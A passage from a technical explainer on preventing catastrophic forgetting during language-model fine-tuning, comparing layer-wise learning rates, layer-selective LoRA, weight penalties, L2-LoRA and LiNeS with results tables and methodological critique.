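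Importance often changes gradually with depth, so neighbouring layers usually get similar rates. Shuffling destroys this pattern, and the shuffled runs might then do badly because adjacent layers are learning at very different speeds. Reversing the order of the multipliers, so that the last layer gets the first layer's rate, would keep the gradual pattern while still assigning most rates to the wrong layers. Both shuffling and reversing should exchange rates only between layers of the same size, or the average rate will change.

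Runs need to be compared at equal new-task performance, for example when each has achieved 95% of the tuned uniform run's improvement, because comparing them after the same number of steps would favour whichever learned least. Slower runs should get extra steps to reach that point, and any that never do should count as failures rather than be left out of the results. It would help to hold the base rate constant after warmup, as *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* did. Under a decaying schedule, the rate is still high when a halfway checkpoint is saved, so that checkpoint isn't comparable with a finished run.

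Every allocation should also have its own sweep of base rates, as Liu and colleagues did. Plotting retention against new-task performance for all the saved checkpoints then gives one curve per allocation. The rate-matched control becomes a point on the uniform curve, so there is no need to decide which kind of average to match. As when choosing λ, the final scores should come from examples not used to choose rates or checkpoints.

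The smaller the effect the test should detect, the more seeds it needs. If retention typically varies by 1 point between seeds, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Only a gap of more than about 1.3 points would be convincing, and most of the gains in the speech experiment were smaller. Using the same order of training examples for every allocation should cancel some of the variation. Testing three allocations (uniform, importance-based and shuffled) at five base rates, with five seeds for each combination, would take 75 runs, which is manageable for a model with 1 billion weights.

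The sweep should continue until lowering the uniform rate further no longer improves retention. At that point, a lower average rate can't explain any advantage the importance-based runs still have. A null result would be informative only if the multipliers varied enough across layers to matter, so the test should include a λ of about 0.8 as well as 0.4.

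## Other ways to protect the same layers

A lower learning rate slows a layer's changes without stopping them. Other methods leave some layers out of training, penalise changes more heavily in some layers than in others, or shrink a layer's changes after training. All of them require choosing which layers to protect, and those choices conflict between methods.

### Training the layers most sensitive to the new task

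A method can choose which layers to train without considering the old abilities. In October 2026, Pang and colleagues introduced layer-selective LoRA, which adds trainable LoRA matrices only to the layers most sensitive to the new task.

They define a layer's sensitivity as its average Fisher information on new-task examples. Computing this requires gradients, so they use a substitute that takes less computation. They run 100 of the new task's inputs through the pretrained model and measure the cosine similarity between the vector that enters each layer and the vector that leaves it. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as their directions diverge. Every layer with a similarity below 0.85 gets LoRA matrices.

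The measurement takes 2.8 seconds on Llama 3.2 3B. Layers with low similarity tended to have high Fisher information, with rank correlations between −0.76 and −0.91 across four models and two tasks. These low-similarity layers are often the early layers and the last few.

Pang and colleagues trained the models on maths problems and used three multiple-choice tests of common sense to measure retention. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average scores were:

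| Training | Maths | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| LoRA in all layers | 65.8 | 43.8 |
| The same, with an elastic-weight penalty | 65.2 | 50.9 |
| The same, with an equal penalty on all movement | 65.2 | 52.5 |
| Layer-selective LoRA | 66.9 | 58.1 |

Layer-selective LoRA improved maths the most and lost only 1 point of retention. Across the four models, it used 4% to 14% less memory and took 10% to 30% less time than LoRA in all layers.

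### Old importance and new-task sensitivity

This result is hard to reconcile with importance-based learning rates. Pang and colleagues note that an earlier pruning method used the same similarity score to find redundant layers, on the assumption that a model can do without a layer that barely changes its input. By that standard, layer-selective LoRA trains the layers that the pretrained model needs most, while an importance-based scheme would give those layers lower learning rates.

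A layer's importance to old abilities is computed from old data and estimates the harm of changing that layer, while its sensitivity to the new task is computed from new data and estimates the benefit. A layer can be high on one, both, or neither.

The table below lists four invented layers, one for each case. Under Adam, the best learning rate for small steps is proportional to the new-task gradient divided by the curvature of the old loss, as shown earlier. The last two columns show the effect of using only one of these quantities.

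| Layer | New-task gradient | Old-loss curvature | Best relative rate | Importance only, λ = 0.4 | Sensitivity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0 |

The methods differ in how they treat layer B, but not in how they treat A or D. Changing B helps the new task most, but also does some of the most harm to pretrained knowledge. Importance-based scaling lowers B's learning rate, while selection by sensitivity trains B at the full rate. The best rate for B is between these two and is the same as the best rate for C, which has little effect on either task.

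Both simple rules still beat equal rates. For the same small improvement on the new task, importance-based scaling causes 76% of the damage that equal rates cause, and selection by sensitivity causes 78%. An experiment in which one rule works therefore doesn't refute the other. The best rates cause only 47% of the damage, so a method that measured both quantities might do considerably better than either rule.

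Layers like B may be common. *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning?* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured each layer's importance to general text and found it highest in the first four layers and the last, at least for one of the attention matrices. Pang and colleagues found high sensitivity to maths and code in much the same layers. Some of this overlap may be an artefact, since a layer with large gradients on all kinds of text will score high on both measures.

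To edit single facts in a model, *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) picks layers with large gradients for both the old and the new knowledge, because the aim is to overwrite one with the other. In ordinary fine-tuning, changing such a layer means trading off pretrained knowledge against learning the new task. If no other layer can learn the task, a lower learning rate will only delay the loss of that knowledge.

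### The effect of training fewer layers

Layer-selective LoRA also trains fewer layers than ordinary LoRA, which could reduce forgetting whichever layers it picks. With the same learning rate and number of steps, fewer weights move, so the model as a whole changes less. This is the same problem as the lower average rate in layer-wise scaling. Pang and colleagues controlled for it by training the same number of layers chosen at random. The retention scores after maths training were:

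| Model | Before training | All layers | Random layers | Selected layers | Share of the gain that random layers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4 | 25.8 | 27.1 | 31.8 | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.1 | 43.8 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.0 | 25.4 | 29.1 | 34.8 | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 46.2 | 16% |

On Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all the improvement in retention came from training fewer layers. Choosing which layers to train added only 1.4 points to retention, along with 1.6 points in maths. On Mistral 7B, training randomly chosen layers hardly improved retention, so most of the gain came from the choice of layers. Pang and colleagues give one random result per model, so chance could explain some of the difference between the models.

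The results for the other two models are less informative. Random guessing would score about 28% on these tests, and the original 1B and 8B models did only slightly better. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 32.0 to 61.7 after LoRA training on code, which is unlikely to have added common-sense knowledge. The original model probably already contained much of that knowledge but didn't produce answers in the expected form. For these models, the "retention" score may mostly reflect how they format their answers.

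Pang and colleagues also tested PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the largest components of the pretrained matrices. When they applied it to every layer of Llama 3.2 3B, without layer selection, it scored 66.2 in maths and 59.0 in retention, about as well as layer-selective LoRA. Adding layer selection raised these scores to 67.6 and 64.7.

A comparison between sets of layers also has to account for how much each run learns. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) froze different parts of a model while teaching it new facts. Forgetting rose with the number of new facts learned, regardless of which part was trained. Differences in how much was learned can't easily explain Pang and colleagues' results, because the maths scores they reported were almost equal, but they may explain other cases where freezing seems to protect a model.

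The most informative additional run would train the same number of layers but select them for their low importance to old abilities. This would directly compare the two selection rules.

### Evidence for protecting the early layers

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *L2-LoRA*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about early layers. They trained only the lowest or only the highest layers of Llama 2 7B on maths, then tested its general knowledge on MMLU and its simple arithmetic on AddSub, a set of word problems.

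| Layers trained | MMLU | AddSub |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.95 | 3.29 |
| Lowest 2 | 40.37 | 3.29 |
| Lowest 6 | 41.71 | 11.14 |
| Highest 2 | 43.85 | 13.42 |
| Highest 6 | 43.88 | 17.22 |

Training the two lowest layers lowered the general knowledge score by 3.6 points and taught the model nothing, while training the two highest barely lowered that score and raised the arithmetic score by 10 points. Both cases trained two layers, so the number of layers can't explain the difference.

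These results are evidence against training the early layers, but they don't directly contradict layer-selective LoRA, which also trains the last layers. Training early layers may do less harm when other layers are trained too. Consistent with this, training six low layers did less damage than training two. The arithmetic scores are also poor, so training a few top layers may not be enough to learn maths well. The models differ too. Running layer-selective LoRA with and without its early layers, while keeping the number of trained layers equal, could settle the question.

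### Evidence for training the middle

A third recommendation is to fine-tune the middle layers and leave the first and last layers unchanged. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions and found that the last layers changed most, in both weights and outputs. They conclude that forgetting happens mainly in those layers and that the middle layers can learn new material more safely.

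They tested this by dividing OLMo2 models into five equal blocks of layers and adding LoRA matrices to only some blocks, keeping the number of trained weights roughly constant. On grade-school maths problems, the 7B model scored 37.5% with LoRA in the second block from the input, compared with 28% with LoRA in all layers. The larger models gained less: the 13B model scored 30% compared with 27%, and the 32B model scored 32% compared with 29%. The best choice of blocks differed for each model. Comparing the best of several choices with a single all-layer run makes the advantage look larger than it is.

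A cleaner comparison trained one tenth of the 13B model's layers at a time to detect hateful text. Accuracy was 45.0% for the first tenth, 47.7% for the fifth tenth and 38.2% for the last. This supports training the middle layers, but the comparison measured only new learning, not how much pretrained knowledge the model kept.

The evidence on retention is much weaker. Zhao, Gong and colleagues measured perplexity on the text of two instruction datasets, including IFEval. On IFEval, the original 13B model had a perplexity of 14.53. LoRA in all layers raised it to 14.70, and LoRA in two middle blocks raised it to 14.54, which are increases of about 0.012 and 0.001 in loss per token. Using only the middle blocks avoided nearly all of the forgetting, but even LoRA in all layers caused very little. These runs also used a different set of blocks from the one that did best on maths, so no single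 run showed both benefits.

Swapping layers between the original and fine-tuned 13B models had similarly small effects. Replacing the first or last fifth of the layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.3.

Findings about the role of depth disagree, so any fixed rule based on it is risky. *Layers Matter* (2026) found that the early layers were most sensitive in pretrained image networks, but its results on a small network trained from scratch suggested that the later layers were. *TopoTuner* (2026), which trains selected parts of language models, reports that freezing layers in order of depth was ineffective. It also tried two ways of ranking the parts, and neither was best in every case.

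### Layer significance in alignment

Researchers can train a model to find out which layers a new task needs, instead of predicting them. Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, fine-tuned models to behave as assistants, then learned a number between 0 and 1 for each weight matrix to scale its change from its pretrained value. A matrix is unimportant if the model still fits the assistant data when the matrix's change is scaled towards zero. Like layer-selective LoRA, this method measures what the new task needs and uses no old data.

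Shi, Lu and colleagues found that the matrices needed for alignment were nearly the same across three datasets. They took the top 75% of matrices for each dataset, then divided the number in both sets by the number in at least one, and got about 0.9. Two random sets of this size would score 0.6, so agreement between datasets was well above chance. Between Llama 2 and Mistral models they report 0.70, which is not far above chance, so a ranking from one model family may be of limited use for another.

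Freezing the least important quarter of the matrices helped slightly. With LoRA on Llama 2 7B, it raised MMLU from 44.58 to 45.78, while freezing random matrices lowered it to 44.23 or 43.98, so training fewer matrices did not by itself improve the score here. On a conversation test marked out of 10, freezing the least important matrices gained 0.2 to 0.3 points. But the paper gives scores of 4.33 and 4.15 for what appears to be the same model, so that gain may be partly noise.

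Producing the ranking takes a partial fine-tuning run and then about 11 minutes of computation. A ranking made a quarter of the way through training closely matched the final one. The method's main weakness for preventing forgetting is that a matrix important to the new task may also be essential to old abilities, and the method would let it change.

### Penalising movement

A penalty offers a compromise for layers that matter to both tasks. Song, Xu and colleagues give every weight its own penalty, as elastic weight consolidation does, and every layer an additional coefficient:

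total loss = new loss + strength × sum over layers of (layer coefficient × sum of importance × movement²)

To get the importance scores, they first train LoRA matrices on the Pile, a large public collection of text. At each step, they estimate how much each weight's movement lowered the loss. They add up these contributions and divide the sum by the square of the total distance the weight moved. A weight that lowered the loss a lot while moving only a little gets a high score.

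A softmax converts the overall size of each layer's scores into a layer coefficient by exponentiating the sizes and scaling the results to add up to 1. The coefficients therefore depend heavily on the units of the scores. Layers with sizes of 1, 2 and 5 get coefficients of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.94, but dividing all the sizes by 100 gives 0.33, 0.33 and 0.34. The learning-rate formula that rescales scores between their minimum and maximum doesn't have this problem.

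The table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B after training on three new tasks. Retention is perplexity on general text, so lower is better.

| Penalty | Science questions | Physical common sense | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.31 | 5.58 | 5.15 |
| On weights, without layer coefficients | 4.75 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| On weights, with layer coefficients | 4.64 | 4.90 | 4.64 |

The penalty on individual weights accounts for 80% to 91% of the improvement, and the layer coefficients account for the rest. On GPT-J, an older model, the coefficients improved perplexity by only 0.01 on each task. This suggests that differences between weights matter more than differences between layers, which is a problem for methods that treat all weights in a layer alike. The small benefit of the coefficients is also uncertain, because removing them can change the overall strength of the penalty.

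The original model's perplexity was 4.94, so the model scored better after the full method than before it. All the runs in the table began with training on the Pile, and the retention test used the same kind of text, so some of the apparent retention is new learning.

Scoring for the 3B model took 1.2 hours and 1.3 gigabytes of storage, compared with 26 hours and 12 gigabytes for a penalty based on Fisher information. Scoring still requires general text similar to the pretraining data, which users may not have if the developer kept that data private.

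Zhang, Xie and Zhang propose L2-LoRA, a simpler method that needs no old data. It penalises the square of the LoRA changes, with a separate strength for each layer. The strengths are meant to come from causal tracing, which adds noise to the input, restores one layer's original output, and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. In practice, the researchers skip this measurement and use a fixed curve, which makes L2-LoRA another rule based on depth. The lowest third of the layers gets the full penalty, the highest third gets a small one, and the strength drops steeply in between.

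After the original Llama 7B was fine-tuned on common-sense questions, it scored 28.3 on MMLU with L2-LoRA and 23.1 with ordinary LoRA, compared with 29.8 before training. The 23.1 comes from another paper, and in Zhang, Xie and Zhang's own run on the same data, LoRA scored 25.7, which halves the gap between the two methods. After three tasks in a row, the scores were 23.6 with L2-LoRA and 23.3 with ordinary LoRA. Guessing gives 25 on MMLU, so by then neither model showed measurable general knowledge.

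One row of subject scores also appears twice in the results, under different methods and stages, so at least one entry is probably a copying error. The researchers did not test a penalty of equal strength in every layer. This omission matters because an equal penalty recovered more than half of the retention lost with LoRA in Pang and colleagues' results for Llama 3.2 3B.

### Shrinking the changes after training

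The protection can also come after fine-tuning. Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, subtract the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones, shrink the differences in the early layers, and add them back to the pretrained weights. The multiplier grows steadily with depth:

multiplier of layer i = γ + (1 − γ) × (i − 1) ÷ (number of layers − 1)

With γ = 0.2 and 12 layers, the first layer keeps 20% of its change, the sixth about 56%, and the last all of it.

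The two-weight example, with an old loss of ½(9x² + y²) and a new task that requires x + y = 1, shows how shrinking weight changes after training relates to scaling learning rates. Ordinary training ends at (0.5, 0.5). Shrinking the change in x to 60% gives (0.3, 0.5), with an old loss of 0.53 and a new loss of 0.02. Training with a multiplier of 0.6 for x passes through the same point but continues to (0.375, 0.625), where the new loss is zero and the old loss is 0.83. When some layers learn more slowly, the others can compensate during training, but they can't compensate for changes that are shrunk afterward.

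Wang, Favero and colleagues tested LiNeS on the image-and-text model CLIP. They fine-tuned the model on each of eight image tasks and measured its accuracy on the other seven. They also tried learning rates that vary with depth, in one of the few direct comparisons between the two approaches.

| Method | New task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 48.3 | 48.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.5 | 38.0 |
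| LiNeS | 90.3 | 48.0 |
| Rates rising evenly from zero at the first layer | 90.7 | 46.9 |
| Rates halving with each layer down | 89.6 | 46.0 |
| First half of the layers frozen | 90.4 | 46.8 |
| Only the last layer trained | 85.6 | 46.6 |

LiNeS did best on the other tasks, but the evenly rising learning rates recovered 86% of the lost accuracy and slightly improved the new-task score. This is good evidence that layer-wise rates can reduce forgetting without hurting new learning, at least in an image model. However, freezing half the layers did just as well, and the comparison did not include a run with a uniformly lower rate. The comparison also favours LiNeS, because the researchers tuned γ for each model using validation data from the other tasks but used a single fixed setting for each learning-rate scheme.

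Shrinking the changes in CLIP's late layers instead made new-task accuracy fall sharply, and the other tasks recovered less.

The results were much weaker on T5, a language model with an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. Shrinking the changes to the decoder's early layers improved performance on other tasks only slightly, and doing the same in the encoder hurt performance on the new task. Fine-tuning had improved T5's performance on the other tasks, so there was little forgetting to undo.

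With LiNeS, trying another strength takes only a new evaluation, while every new λ takes another training run. The multipliers could come from importance scores instead of depth. Checking a set of scores this way before using them for training would take little compute, although the best strength after training may not be the best one during training.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Training memory | Old data | Returning to the original model | Protection |
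|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance-based learning rates | Same as full fine-tuning | Needed for the scores | Requires a saved copy | Slows important layers but sets no limit on movement |
| Layer-selective LoRA | Slightly less than LoRA | Not needed | Remove the added matrices | Keeps unselected layers' weights fixed but lets selected ones move freely |
| Layer-weighted penalty | LoRA plus a score for each weight | Needed for a separate training stage | Remove the added matrices | Pulls important weights back harder as they move further |
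| L2-LoRA | About the same as LoRA | Not needed with the fixed curve | Remove the added matrices | Pulls all layers back, the lowest ones hardest |
| LiNeS | Same as the training it follows | Needed only to choose γ | Requires a saved copy | Cuts early changes by a chosen amount |

Removing LoRA matrices restores the original model only if they are still separate from its weights.

Importance-based learning rates make sense when a task needs full fine-tuning and there is enough memory for it, along with good examples of the old abilities. They suit cases where the model still forgets slightly too much under a well-tuned uniform rate, since they add little overhead and don't change the loss function. They are also easy to combine with LiNeS.

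LoRA is a better starting point when memory is limited or the original model must be recoverable without storing a second full copy. Someone with no old data could try layer-selective LoRA, but would need to test how well it retains the abilities that matter. A penalty or LiNeS gives more control when forgetting must stay below a fixed limit, because its strength can be increased until the model meets that limit.

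None of these methods solves the problem of a layer that both tasks need. It may be better to add capacity for such a layer, as ADEPT does with copied layers. *Grow, Don't Overwrite* (2026) also adds new weights and leaves the old ones in place. In that paper, expanding only the 9 or 10 layers that changed most in a trial fine-tuning run worked as well as expanding every layer, and it reduced the trained weights from 60% of the full model's size to about 30%.
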